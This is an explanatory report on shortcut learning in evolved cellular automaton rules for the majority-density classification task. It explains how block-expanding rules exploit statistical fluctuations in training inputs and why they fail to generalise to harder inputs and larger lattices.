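# Shortcut learning in evolved rules: why strategies that exploit statistical fluctuations in test inputs fail to generalise

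## Background: a majority vote that no single cell can see

Shortcut learning is a failure of search procedures that score candidate rules on a sample of inputs. The designer wants a rule that performs the intended computation, which gives the right output for every input the task covers, but the search is guided only by scores on the sample. If a simple clue correlates with the right answer in that sample, a rule that relies on the clue, called a shortcut, can score nearly as well as one that performs the intended computation, and it is often far easier to find. The shortcut fails on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. The problem appeared in genetic algorithms in the 1990s, and it also occurs in current systems in which a language model writes and revises candidate programs.

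The best-documented case comes from the Santa Fe Institute, where researchers spent much of the 1990s looking for rules that make a row of cells decide whether it started with more 1s than 0s. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) reports 300 independent runs of this search. Most runs ended in a block-expanding rule, which gives one default answer unless it meets a long block of the opposite state, which it then spreads over the whole row. A few ended in particle rules, which use moving boundaries to compare the sizes of neighbouring regions. The rules, inputs and scores are simple enough to write out in full, so one can say exactly which clue a rule relies on and when that clue misleads.

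### Cellular automata

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in state 0 or 1, that all update at once by the same fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and the states of a few neighbours on each side. The number of neighbours on each side is called the radius. The row closes into a ring, so the first and last cells are neighbours. The lattice size, N, is the number of cells. The starting pattern of 0s and 1s is called the initial configuration and serves as the input.

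A small neighbourhood has few possible patterns, so a list can hold the entire rule. This list is the rule table. With radius 1 the neighbourhood is three cells, which can form eight patterns, and each pattern needs one output bit. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, illustrated the idea with this table:

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
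|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each cell takes the state that at least two of the three cells hold, so this is a local majority rule. Here is one update on a ring of 11 cells:

```
before:  1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1
after:   1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
```

The third cell from the left holds a 0 between two 1s, so its pattern is 101 and the table gives 1. The fourth cell holds a 1 between two 0s, so its pattern is 010 and it changes to 0. The first cell's left neighbour is the eleventh cell, so its pattern is 111 and it stays at 1. All eleven look-ups use the old row, even when a cell's neighbours are about to change.

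The rules in the Santa Fe experiments have radius 3, so each neighbourhood has seven cells and can form 2^7 = 128 patterns. A rule table is therefore a string of 128 output bits. There are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to try them all.

### The density classification task

In density classification, a rule must turn every cell to 1 if the input's density, its fraction of 1s, is above one half, and every cell to 0 if the density is below one half. The experimenters gave the automaton 2N steps and used odd values of N so that ties could not occur. They counted an answer as wrong if even one cell was wrong at the end.

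A majority vote is trivial for an ordinary computer, which needs only a loop and a counter. Crutchfield and colleagues pointed out that it is equally trivial for a neural network in which every input feeds into a single output unit. A cellular automaton has no counter and no unit that receives all the inputs. In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) identified two things the task requires that a small neighbourhood does not provide.

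One difficulty is that information has to travel a distance of order N, because the 1s may lie anywhere on the ring and the right answer for each cell depends on cells far away. At radius 3, a cell can influence only cells up to three places away in one step. Two cells on opposite sides of a 149-cell ring are 74 places apart, so the state of one cannot affect the other in fewer than 25 steps.

The other difficulty is memory. Someone who scans the row from one end has to keep a running tally, whose size in bits grows only with log N. Counting the 1s takes 8 bits for 149 cells and 10 bits for 999. But each cell holds a single bit whatever the size of the ring, so if the automaton keeps a tally at all, it must do so as a pattern spread over many cells.

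Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, kept the local majority rule but changed the wiring. If every node reads every other node, the network finds the majority in one step. It also succeeds if just one node reads the whole network and the others form a line behind it, each copying the node in front. Finding the majority is evidently easy when at least one node can read the whole network. Balbi and colleagues do not know of any family of majority networks that solves the task at every size while each node reads only a fixed number of others, as the cells of a cellular automaton must.

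Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state, finite-radius rule for cellular automata on a ring classifies every input correctly at all lattice sizes. Any rule found by a search is therefore an approximation, and its score measures how often it is right.

### Why the local majority rule fails

The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value in its own neighbourhood, can fail. In the 11-cell example, the starting row has six 1s and five 0s, so the correct outcome is all 1s. After one update the row has five 1s and six 0s, and it never changes again, because every cell now has the same value as at least one of its two neighbours.

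The row froze, and its majority also changed from 1s to 0s along the way. That change would make any rule fail, because an automaton's next step depends only on the present row. If the second row had been the input, the correct outcome would have been all 0s, but the first row should have ended as all 1s. Both rows have the same future, so the rule must get one of them wrong. Balbi and colleagues state more generally that a rule that solves the task perfectly can never let the majority change sides during the run.

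With radius 3, the freezing works in the same way on a larger scale. In a block of four adjacent 1s, even the cells at the ends can see all four 1s, counting themselves. That is a majority of the seven votes, so the block survives every update. A block of four 0s survives for the same reason. An input that contains one block of each kind can therefore never become uniform, and more than 99 in 100 random rows of 149 cells contain both. After a few steps, the row consists of stripes of solid 1s and solid 0s, and nothing in the rule makes one value replace the other.

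Crutchfield and colleagues tested the radius-3 majority rule on 10,000 random inputs at each of three lattice sizes (149, 599 and 999 cells). It scored zero at all three sizes, whereas a rule that ignores its input and turns every cell to 0 is right about half the time.

### One generation of the genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm searches by keeping the best-scoring candidates and recombining and mutating them to make new ones. Here, each candidate is a rule table, written as a string of 128 output bits. The settings below come from the 1998 account. The search starts with 100 random strings, chosen so that their fractions of 1s are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each generation then goes as follows.

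The program draws 100 fresh inputs on a ring of N = 149 cells. It runs every rule on every input until the row stops changing or 298 steps have passed. A rule's training score, called fitness in the papers, is the fraction of the 100 inputs that it classified fully correctly. The program ranks the rules by this score, breaking ties at random, and copies the top 20 unchanged into the next generation.

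The other 80 places go to offspring of those 20. The program picks two of the survivors at random, cuts both strings at the same random position and swaps the tails to make two new strings. It then flips each bit with probability 0.016, or about two flips per string. A survivor can be a parent any number of times. A run lasts 100 generations and tests at most about 8,000 rules, a tiny fraction of the 2^128 possible ones, so the outcome depends heavily on which kinds of rule are easy to reach by small improvements.

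Because the inputs are new in each generation, a rule's training score depends partly on chance. A rule that would be right on 90% of all such inputs will typically score between 0.87 and 0.93 on a sample of 100. Some rules survive by luck, but they are tested on another 100 inputs in the next generation. Mitchell and colleagues argued in their 1996 review that a rule which lasts for many generations has in effect been tested on a large number of inputs and done well, so it is probably better than the rules it displaced. The failures of the surviving rules therefore cannot be explained by their having in some sense memorised a small fixed set of inputs.

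Crutchfield and colleagues chose radius 3 after trying smaller neighbourhoods, because they wanted the simplest automata that could do clearly better than chance. None of the 256 rules of radius 1 scored much above 0.5 on random inputs. In 300 runs of the search at radius 2, the best rule scored 0.58 on 149 cells but only about 0.5 on the larger rings. Scores were much higher at radius 3.

### Two ways of drawing inputs

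A ring of 149 cells has 2^149 possible inputs, so any score has to come from a sample, and that score depends heavily on the sampling method.

Unbiased sampling sets each cell by a fair coin toss. Every possible row is then equally likely, but nearly all rows have a density close to one half. The number of 1s among N cells has variance N/4, so the density has a standard deviation of √(N/4)/N = 1/(2√N). At N = 149 this is 0.041, or about six cells, and about 95% of the inputs have densities between 0.42 and 0.58. The standard deviation falls to 0.020 on a ring of 599 cells and 0.016 on a ring of 999.

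Density-uniform sampling first draws a density, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then fills the row to match. About 30% of its inputs have a density above 0.7, compared with fewer than one in a million under fair-coin sampling. Only about 16% have a density between 0.42 and 0.58, the range that contains almost all fair-coin inputs.

The Santa Fe group trained on density-uniform inputs because the search very rarely found a good rule when they scored rules only on inputs with a density near one half, which are the hardest to classify. Even a crude rule can correctly classify an input with 90% 1s, so including easier inputs lets selection favour crude rules over worse ones.

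Crutchfield and colleagues tested the finished rules on the harder, fair-coin inputs. A rule's test score is the fraction of 10,000 separately sampled inputs that it classifies fully correctly. They computed this score at 149 cells, the size used in the search, and at 599 and 999 cells. Repeated measurements of the same rule differ by only about 0.005. They regarded the test score as a lower bound on a rule's performance under other measures. That seems fair for most natural ways of drawing inputs, but not for inputs chosen to exploit a particular rule's weakness.

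The test uses many more inputs than training does, so its score is more precise. Those inputs also come from a different distribution, so the two scores measure different things. A rule can therefore do very well in training and poorly on the test without any bad luck in the sampling.

Researchers still use the task and still have to make this choice. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained automata in which a small neural network replaces the rule table and each cell carries eight numbers instead of one bit. Singh drew densities evenly between 0.35 and 0.65 and rejected every input within 0.04 of a tie, to keep the correct answer unambiguous. The main ring had 50 cells. On a ring of 149, the same margin would reject about two thirds of fair-coin inputs.

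### Packard's experiment and the attempt to repeat it

The idea of evolving automata for this task goes back to Norman Packard's 1988 paper *Adaptation Toward the Edge of Chaos*. Packard was testing the hypothesis that rules capable of complex computation lie near the "edge of chaos", a supposed transition between automata that quickly settle into simple patterns and automata whose patterns look random. He used the fraction of 1s in the rule table as a rough guide to a rule's position relative to this transition. He evolved radius-3 rules on density classification and found that the final populations clustered around fractions of 0.23 and 0.83, close to where he had placed the transition.

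In 1993 Mitchell and colleagues tried to repeat this. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they substituted values they considered reasonable, with 300 inputs per generation, 50 survivors, and partial credit for each correct cell. Their 30 runs ended with rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57 instead. In a shorter paper from the same year, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber reported that roughly 66% of Packard's final rules lay in the bins around the transition, compared with 5 out of 3,000 in the repeat. They did not know what caused the difference but suspected extra sources of randomness in Packard's algorithm. They concluded that the published evidence for the hypothesis had not held up, but left the hypothesis itself open.

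The researchers still had to explain why their own rules clustered where they did, so they watched how the rules changed the row of cells step by step. In all 30 runs, the search had found the same kind of strategy, which relied on statistical fluctuations in the inputs.

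## How a block of equal cells stands in for a count

One version of the strategy spreads blocks of 1s, and the other spreads blocks of 0s. Mitchell and colleagues explained in 1993 that both "rely on statistical fluctuations in the initial configurations". Even in a random row, some stretches hold more 1s than others. A solid block of 1s will probably appear somewhere if 1s are well in the majority, and probably won't if they are well in the minority. The presence of a block is therefore a good guide to the majority, and finding one requires no counting.

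### A default, a trigger and a spreading block

Crutchfield and colleagues printed the complete tables of two block-expanding rules from different runs. The 0-expanding rule turns the row to all 1s by default and spreads any block of eight or more 0s. The 1-expanding rule turns the row to all 0s by default and spreads any block of seven or more 1s.

The default comes from the balance of outputs in the rule table. In the 1-expanding rule, 74 of the 128 neighbourhood patterns give 0 and 54 give 1. On a fair-coin input, where every pattern is equally likely, about 42% of the cells will hold a 1 after one step. Patterns with few 1s then become more common, and 22 of the 29 patterns with at most two 1s also give 0. The 1s thin out and soon disappear, unless something in the row prevents it.

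This also explains the clusters that puzzled the researchers when they repeated Packard's experiment. The fraction of 1s in the table is 0.42 for the 1-expanding rule and 0.57 for the 0-expanding rule, very close to the values of 0.43 and 0.57 where the evolved rules clustered. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that a rule that spreads blocks of 1s must not create such a block from an input with few 1s, because it would then spread the error. A table with more 0s than 1s among its outputs makes this error less likely than a balanced table does.

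The trigger is easiest to see on a nearly empty row. Applying the printed table of the 1-expanding rule to seven adjacent 1s among 0s, and then to six, gives these sequences:

```
          seven 1s             six 1s
step 0    0011111110000000     0011111100000000
step 1    0011111100100000     0011111001000000
step 2    0011111111100000     0011011111000000
step 3    0011111111001000     0100111010010000
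step 4    0011111111111000     0001000100010000
step 5    0011111111110010     0000000000000000
```

The block of seven grows to the right by two cells every two steps. On odd steps it loses its last cell while a stray 1 appears a little further right, and on even steps the gap between the block and that 1 fills in. The left edge never moves, but the cells form a ring, so the right edge eventually comes round to meet it.

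The block of six starts out the same way, and its first step leaves five consecutive 1s. The third of these has the neighbourhood 0111110, for which the table gives 0, so a hole opens. In the longer block, the third cell has the neighbourhood 0111111, for which the table gives 1, and the block stays solid. The shorter block has no 1s left three steps after the hole opens.

If the other 142 cells of a 149-cell ring all hold 0s, the block of seven 1s fills the ring in about 145 steps, well within the limit of 298. All 1s is the wrong answer, since the row started with only seven. Such rows are extremely rare among random inputs, so a rule that gets them wrong barely lowers its training score.

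Researchers usually follow this process in a space-time diagram, which stacks the successive rows with time running down the page, 1s in black and 0s in white. Under the 1-expanding rule, a lone block of 1s in a row of 0s would appear as a black wedge with one vertical side and one side that slopes outward by about a cell per step. Crutchfield and colleagues show this rule on two inputs, with densities of 0.44 and 0.52. The first diagram starts as a speckled line and soon turns entirely white. In the second, a black region grows from a block of 1s until it covers the ring. Both answers are correct, although the inputs differ in density by only 0.08, or about 12 cells.

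Evolved rules don't follow this description exactly. A block of 1s with a gap or two can also start the spread. The first block-expanding rules to appear in a run also often carried out the strategy badly. Mitchell and colleagues showed one that spread a block that was too short and so misclassified an input with density 0.39. Another spread its blocks so slowly that an input with density 0.59 reached all 1s only at step 480, long after the time limit. A third created a block of 1s that was not in the input, whose density was 0.45, and then spread it over the whole ring. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, a fuller analysis by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber from 1994, found that later generations largely corrected such faults, though even the best rules still misclassified some inputs. Most of the remaining errors occurred because a block of equal cells is an unreliable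 clue to the density of the whole input.

### Why long blocks track density

Crutchfield and colleagues describe the correlation between blocks and density in words. The rough formula and arithmetic that follow are this report's reconstruction, not a result from the Santa Fe papers.

Suppose that each cell holds a 1 with probability p, independently of the others. A run of at least seven 1s begins wherever seven 1s follow a 0, which happens at any given place with probability (1 − p)p^7. A ring of N cells has N such places, so the average number of runs is Np^7(1 − p). Long runs are rare and nearly independent of one another, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under that distribution, the chance of no event at all is e raised to minus the average. Hence

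P(at least one run of seven 1s) ≈ 1 − exp(−Np^7(1 − p)).

For a ring of 149 cells the formula gives:

| Density of 1s | Average number of runs | Chance of at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 3.68 | 0.97 |

The chance that seven given cells all hold a 1 is the density raised to the seventh power. When the density goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance that a single cell holds a 1 rises by a factor of 2.3, but the chance that all seven do rises by a factor of nearly 380. One cell is therefore very weak evidence about the majority, while the presence of a block of seven 1s separates rows with 30% 1s from rows with 70% 1s almost perfectly.

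The approximation is good in the middle of the range. For a fair-coin row, an exact calculation gives 0.45 and the formula gives 0.44. Near a density of 1 the formula fails because it counts the places where runs begin, and a row made almost entirely of 1s has few of them, even though it is certain to contain a run. For instance, a ring of 149 cells with 21 zeros has 128 1s in the 21 gaps between the zeros. If each gap held at most six 1s, the gaps could hold only 126. So every row of 149 cells with a density of about 0.86 or more contains a run of at least seven 1s.

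### How much of the training score the clue can supply

A hypothetical detector only looks for such a run. It outputs "more 1s" if there is a run of seven or more 1s anywhere on the ring, and "more 0s" otherwise. This is an idealised version of the 1-expanding rule, with no almost adjacent blocks and no slow or accidental growth.

Below a density of one half, the detector is right when there is no run, so its accuracy is 1 − P, and above one half it is right when there is a run, so its accuracy is P. The training inputs are density-uniform, so the expected training score is the plain average of these accuracies over all densities from 0 to 1. With P set to 1 above a density of 0.86, the average is about 0.92.

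Among density-uniform inputs, both the presence and the absence of a run reliably predict whether a row has more 1s or 0s. About 93% of the rows that contain a run have more 1s, and about 91% of the rows without one have more 0s.

Most of the score comes from easy inputs. Inputs with densities below 0.3 or above 0.7 make up 60% of the training set, and the detector is right on more than 99% of them. On the other 40% it is right only about 80% of the time, and its errors are concentrated near density one half. There, a run is a very weak indicator of which cell value is in the majority, so the detector, like the evolved rules, does far worse on fair-coin inputs.

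The predicted 0.92 is close to the evolved rules' scores. Crutchfield and colleagues give a training score of about 0.9 as typical for block-expanding rules. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* (1994), reported scores between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on which 100 inputs the program drew. Part of that spread is sampling noise, and the highest-scoring rules in each generation are the luckiest ones, so their scores are probably somewhat above their true accuracy. Some evolved rules may really be a little better than the detector, since almost adjacent blocks carry extra information about density that it ignores, but the clue alone is enough to explain the typical score.

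The same calculation helps to explain the length of the trigger. A short block is a poor clue because it turns up in rows with few 1s, and a long one is poor because it is often missing from rows with many. With the same approximation, the expected training score for each trigger length is:

| Shortest run that counts | Expected training score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.90 |
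| 9 | 0.88 |

The figures are the same for blocks of 0s, because swapping the two states leaves the problem unchanged. The two published rules have triggers of seven 1s and eight 0s, which are at the peak and right beside it. According to Das and colleagues, selection by the genetic algorithm had tuned the block length to be a good predictor for 149 cells and for the inputs on which it tested the rules. A longer ring has more places for a run to occur by chance, so a length tuned to 149 cells no longer fits.

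The neighbourhood is also seven cells wide, which probably helps explain why the rules use blocks of about seven, since a cell can check that many at once. But the neighbourhood width can't have fixed the block length. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the trigger varied from rule to rule and could be longer than a neighbourhood, because the results of adjacent neighbourhoods combine over successive steps. The 1-expanding rule works this way even though its trigger is exactly seven cells long. After one step, the blocks of six and seven in the example above have both lost a cell and are still solid, and only the second step distinguishes them.

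### A local decision that travels far

Crutchfield and colleagues concluded that in block-expanding rules "all the computation is done locally", in finding a large enough block and spreading it. The rules therefore do not combine information from all over the ring, which a majority vote had seemed to require. In their 1996 review, Mitchell and colleagues added that there is no interesting flow of information between distant cells.

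When a block of 1s spreads, it changes cells on the opposite side of the ring, but it carries only a result that a handful of neighbouring cells have already fixed. Its edge gathers no evidence on the way round, because it turns 0s into 1s whether 1s had been common or rare in the region it crosses. If the ring contains two such blocks, they merge without any comparison of their sizes. Spreading can bring all 149 cells to the same state, which the local majority rule could not do, but it doesn't determine which state is correct.

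That omission lowers the score only slightly on density-uniform inputs. A rule that ignores its input scores 0.5, the idealised detector scores about 0.92, and a perfect classifier would score 1. A rule can therefore gain about 0.42 from the clue alone, and comparing distant parts of the row can add only about 0.08 more.

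## Which inputs the shortcut gets wrong

On density-uniform inputs, a typical block-expanding rule is right about 90% of the time. The test used fair-coin inputs, whose densities lie close to one half. There the same kind of rule was right about 65% of the time on rings of 149 cells, and hardly more often than a coin toss on rings of 999. Crutchfield and colleagues give these test scores:

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
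|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, all 0s | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Constant answer, all 1s | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Spreads blocks of eight or more 0s | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Spreads blocks of seven or more 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |

The constant rules also came out of the search, in runs that found nothing better.

Each score is the mean of 100 tests with 10,000 inputs per test. The standard deviation between tests was about 0.005, which is what chance alone produces in 10,000 right-or-wrong results. The mean of 100 tests is ten times as precise as a single test, so the 0.504 at 999 cells is probably a real advantage over a constant answer. The advantage is four extra correct answers in a thousand, too few to detect in a single test.

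The two published rules are not unusually bad for block-expanding rules. Das and colleagues tested another, which spreads blocks of 1s, and it scored 0.652, 0.515 and 0.503 at the three sizes. The best block-expanding rule they found scored about 0.685 on 149 cells.

### Weak evidence near a tie

The fall from about 0.9 in training to about 0.65 in the test must come from the change of inputs, because the rings are the same size in both. A typical fair-coin row of 149 cells has a density about 0.04 above or below one half. According to the formula for runs, the chance that a row contains at least seven consecutive 1s only doubles between densities of 0.46 and 0.54, from 30% to 60%. Between densities of 0.3 and 0.7, it rises from 2% to 97%.

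The idealised detector, which looks only for a run of seven or more 1s, would be right on about 57% of the fair-coin rows with more 1s and 67% of those with more 0s. Its test score would be about 0.62, a little below the evolved rules' scores.

### Larger rings nearly always contain a block

A ring of 599 cells has about four times as many places where a run can begin as a ring of 149. At density one half, the average number of runs of seven or more 1s is 0.58 on 149 cells, 2.3 on 599 and 3.9 on 999. The chance of finding at least one rises from 44% to 90% and then 98%. Crutchfield and colleagues attributed the poor scores on larger rings to this increase, because as blocks become more common at every density, their presence is weaker evidence of the row's density.

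The table below shows the consequences for the detector. The last column repeats the measured scores of the evolved rule that spreads blocks of seven or more 1s.

| Cells | Chance of a run at density one half | Right on rows with more 1s | Right on rows with more 0s | Detector's score | Evolved rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.643 |
| 599 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.513 |
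| 999 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.502 |

The detector outputs "more 1s" for almost every row of 999 cells, so it is right on nearly all the rows that have more 1s and wrong on nearly all the others.

The detector is only a rough model of the evolved rules. It scores slightly lower than they do on 149 cells and slightly higher on the larger rings, and the mismatch is bigger for the rule that spreads 0s. A detector of eight or more 0s would score about 0.60 on 149 cells and 0.58 and 0.55 on the larger rings, whereas the rule scored 0.656, 0.523 and 0.504. This is probably because the evolved rules also spread blocks with a gap or two. These extra triggers add some information on a small ring, but they also make a trigger appear in nearly every row at a smaller ring size than the count of solid runs suggests.

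### Wrong in the same direction almost every time

A test score near 0.5 doesn't show whether a rule's answers near a tie are unpredictable or nearly always the same. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished these cases in 1993 by plotting a rule's accuracy against the density of the input.

The rule was one of the best from a second set of 30 runs, in which a rule earned credit for a row only if every cell was correct at the end. The top scores in those runs were about 0.95 on density-uniform inputs. About 54% of the rule's table entries are 1s, and it spreads blocks of 0s. The researchers took 21 densities between 0 and 1 and generated 500 random inputs close to each. They ran the rule until the row stopped changing or 10N steps had passed, and did this on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells. The time limit was five times the usual 2N, so slow spreading is unlikely to explain the errors.

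On the two larger rings, accuracy was worst when slightly more than half the cells were 1s. The correct outcome for these rows is all 1s, but the rule turned almost every one to all 0s. Most contained a block of 0s long enough to spread, and the rule misclassified every row that did. When slightly fewer than half the cells are 1s, the same blocks lead to the right answer. Shuffling the cells of a misclassified row and running the rule again would almost always give the same wrong answer, because nearly every arrangement contains such a block.

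In the preprint of the same paper, Mitchell and colleagues plotted a different rule, whose table had 42% 1s. Its accuracy was lowest near density 0.42 at all three sizes. They did not say which blocks the rule spreads, but rules with more 0s than 1s in their tables usually spread blocks of 1s, and a rule that does so should make its errors at densities below one half.

On large rings, the shortcut also misclassifies inputs that are far from a tie. Suppose a detector looks for a block of seven or more 0s and receives rows that are 60% 1s. The formula gives an error rate of 14% on 149 cells, 45% on 599 and 63% on 999. A 999-cell row with that density has about 200 more 1s than 0s, but fair-coin sampling practically never produces one, since its density is more than six standard deviations from one half. To find these errors, a tester would have to generate rows at that density, as in the plot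 by density, or build inputs that contain a misleading block.

Testing on a larger ring alone would not have made the problem obvious either. With density-uniform inputs, the detector's score would fall only from 0.92 on 149 cells to about 0.90 on 599 and 0.87 on 999, because most of those inputs are still easy. Mitchell and colleagues did report a significant fall for the evolved rules using such inputs, which fits the evidence that large rings contain more triggers for those rules than for the detector.

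### A block length fitted to 149 cells

The search had tuned the block length to rings of 149 cells. Mitchell and colleagues called this over-fitting to the lattice size and planned to vary the size during the search to prevent it.

The run formula supports this diagnosis, but the fitted length accounts for only part of the loss. Fair-coin inputs also become harder as the ring grows, because their densities lie closer to one half. Choosing the detector's run length anew for each size separates the two effects. A length of nine is about the best for both larger rings and would give test scores of about 0.58 and 0.57. The detector of seven 1s scores 0.54 and 0.51 there, against 0.62 on 149 cells, so the unsuitable length accounts for roughly half of its loss.

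No single trigger length works for all ring sizes. Each time the ring doubles in size, a run must be one cell longer to remain equally likely at density one half. The rule table fixes the trigger, so every block-expanding rule has a ring size beyond which almost every row with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s contains its trigger. Beyond that size, the rule gives the opposite of its default answer to nearly all fair-coin inputs. For example, a rule that turns rows to all 0s unless they contain a long enough block of 1s will turn nearly all of them to all 1s.

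Rules for this task can also fail at other sizes for reasons other than the shortcut. *Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata for Density Classification* (2025) describes a genetic search for quantum cellular automata, in which each cell is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. A rule that classified rows correctly at one size could fail at others because the automaton did not converge. The researchers also searched for a rule that performs well at several sizes, but the computation needed to simulate many qubits limited them to small rings.

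### Short triggers, slow growth and accidental blocks

The evolved rules that scored 0.9 in training were already refined versions of the strategy. The first block-expanding rules to appear in a run made more errors. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated three kinds of error, each with one input on a ring of 149 cells. These errors affect different inputs, and they don't all get worse as the ring grows.

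A trigger that is too short causes errors even on rows with clearly fewer 1s than 0s. At a density of 0.39, as in the published example, the formula gives a 56% chance of a run of five or more 1s but only a 12% chance of a run of seven or more, so a longer trigger removes most, but not all, of these errors.

Slow growth causes errors on rows where the clue is correct. In the example, which had a density of 0.59, the rule spread the blocks of 1s but needed 480 steps to fill the row. The program drew the time limit in those runs at random around a mean of 320 steps, so the row would usually have been unfinished when scored. Partial credit for each correct cell reduced the penalty.

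Such errors are most likely when a row has few blocks, because each block then has to spread a long way. A row has an average of 1.5 runs of seven or more 1s at density 0.59, and about 6 at density 0.8. The errors should be less common on a larger ring. The number of blocks grows with the ring, so the typical distance between them stays about the same, while the time limit of 2N steps gets longer.

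When a rule creates a block by accident, it can give the wrong answer even if the clue, read correctly from the input, would have given the right one. In the example with density 0.45, the whole ring held 1s by step 180, well within the time limit. An accidental block can form wherever 1s happen to lie close together, so a larger ring has more places for one to form. For a rule that spreads 1s, accidental blocks cause errors on rows with more 0s than 1s, as misleading blocks do.

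## Why selection finds the shortcut and stays with it

Of the 300 runs that Crutchfield and colleagues reported in 1998, 280 ended with block-expanding rules, 11 with rules that give a constant answer, and 9 with particle rules. The runs differed only in their random numbers, so one unlucky start can't explain the shortcut. Das and colleagues had also found relatively unsophisticated strategies in most of their runs.

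The 2^128 candidate rules included better ones than the search found. One was a radius-3 rule that Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed by hand for research on computation that survives noise. It scores about 0.98 on density-uniform inputs, compared with about 0.95 for the best rules the search produced in 1993.

### Four stages in a run

The best training score in a run rises in jumps, with long stretches of little change between them. Mitchell and colleagues called these stretches epochs in 1993 and found the same four in each of their 30 runs. In 1994, after a new set of runs, they again described four epochs but defined the first two differently.

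| Stage | 1993 account | Best training score in 1993 | 1994 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random rules, none much better than the rest | about 0.5 | Rules that always give the same answer |
| 2 | Patterns with more 0s mostly give 0, and patterns with more 1s mostly give 1 | 0.6 to 0.7, from generation 1 to 10 | The same answer except on rows with an extreme density |
| 3 | Block expansion | 0.75 to 0.85 at first, usually by generation 20 | Block expansion |
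| 4 | Refined block expansion, with no further gain | 0.90 to 0.95, usually by generation 40 | Refined block expansion, with no further gain |

The first block-expanding rule appeared at generation 9 in one run, with a score of about 0.80, and at generation 20 in another, with a score of about 0.87.

A change in scoring probably explains much of the difference between the two accounts. In the 1993 runs described here, a rule earned partial credit for each cell that was correct at the end. A random rule typically leaves a mixture of 0s and 1s, so it scores about 0.5, and a rule that always produces all 0s does hardly any better. In 1994 a rule earned credit for an input only if every cell was correct. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that random rules then classify almost no inputs correctly, while a rule that always gives the same answer is right on exactly half of them. Always giving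 the same answer was now a large improvement over a random rule, and the 1994 paper counts it as a strategy.

The initial population always contains such rules, because some of its tables are almost all 0s or almost all 1s. A table that is almost all 0s turns nearly any row to all 0s.

This also suggests why 11 runs in 1998 ended with a constant answer. Nearly every run starts with one, and these runs had probably not moved past it by generation 100. Similarly, four runs in the 1994 experiment never got beyond a low score, and the researchers assumed that they would have reached the later stages if they had gone on longer.

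In the last stage, however, extra time didn't help. Mitchell and colleagues took 16 of the 30 runs from 1993 and continued them to 300 generations, but the best scores did not rise significantly. The search kept producing variants of the same strategy with roughly the same score.

### From a constant answer to a spreading block

The 1994 analysis followed the stages in the rule tables. It grouped the 128 neighbourhood patterns by how many 1s they contain and tracked what share of each group gave 1 or 0 over the generations. The steps below describe a run that ends with a rule that spreads 1s. The steps for a run that ends with a rule that spreads 0s are the same with 1s and 0s swapped.

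To always answer with all 0s, a rule must at least give 0 for the eight patterns with six or more 0s. After a few generations, all the surviving rules did so. Most patterns with four or five 0s also gave 0.

In the second stage, the rule began to output 1 for the eight patterns with at least six 1s. A row with very many 1s consists largely of these patterns, so it now fills with 1s instead of emptying. The rule still gives the right answers it gave before on rows with few 1s, and it now also gets some rows with very many 1s right.

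Crossover makes this step easy because the string lists the patterns in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111, so six of the eight patterns with at least six 1s are in the last quarter. If the program swaps the tails of a table that is nearly all 0s and one that is nearly all 1s, one offspring can receive most of the necessary outputs at once. When the researchers turned crossover off, more runs stalled at a low score and the second stage began much later on average.

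Once a run had reached the second stage, though, block expansion followed quickly with or without crossover. It took only a few mutations, and working out which table entries a spreading block uses shows why.

Take a solid block of 1s, longer than seven cells, in a row of 0s. Away from the edges, every cell sees seven equal cells, and those two patterns already have the right outputs. The only other patterns in the row are the ones that straddle an edge, six at each end of the block. For the right edge to advance by one cell per step, they need these outputs:

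| Pattern at the right edge | 1111110 | 1111100 | 1111000 | 1110000 | 1100000 | 1000000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier stages have already fixed the first and last of these. The output for 1100000 is usually 0 by then too, because most patterns with five 0s give 0. Of the remaining three, 1111100 and 1111000 contain more 1s than 0s, and the second stage also makes more of these patterns give 1. Only 1110000 has to give the opposite of its majority. When every edge pattern follows the local majority, as under the local majority rule, the block stands still. Changing the output for 1110000 from 0 to 1 then makes the right edge move.

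Evolved rules don't always use this arrangement. The published 1-expanding rule moves its right edge in a two-step cycle, outputting 0 for 1111000 and 1110000, and 1 for 1100000. But it also depends on just a few entries.

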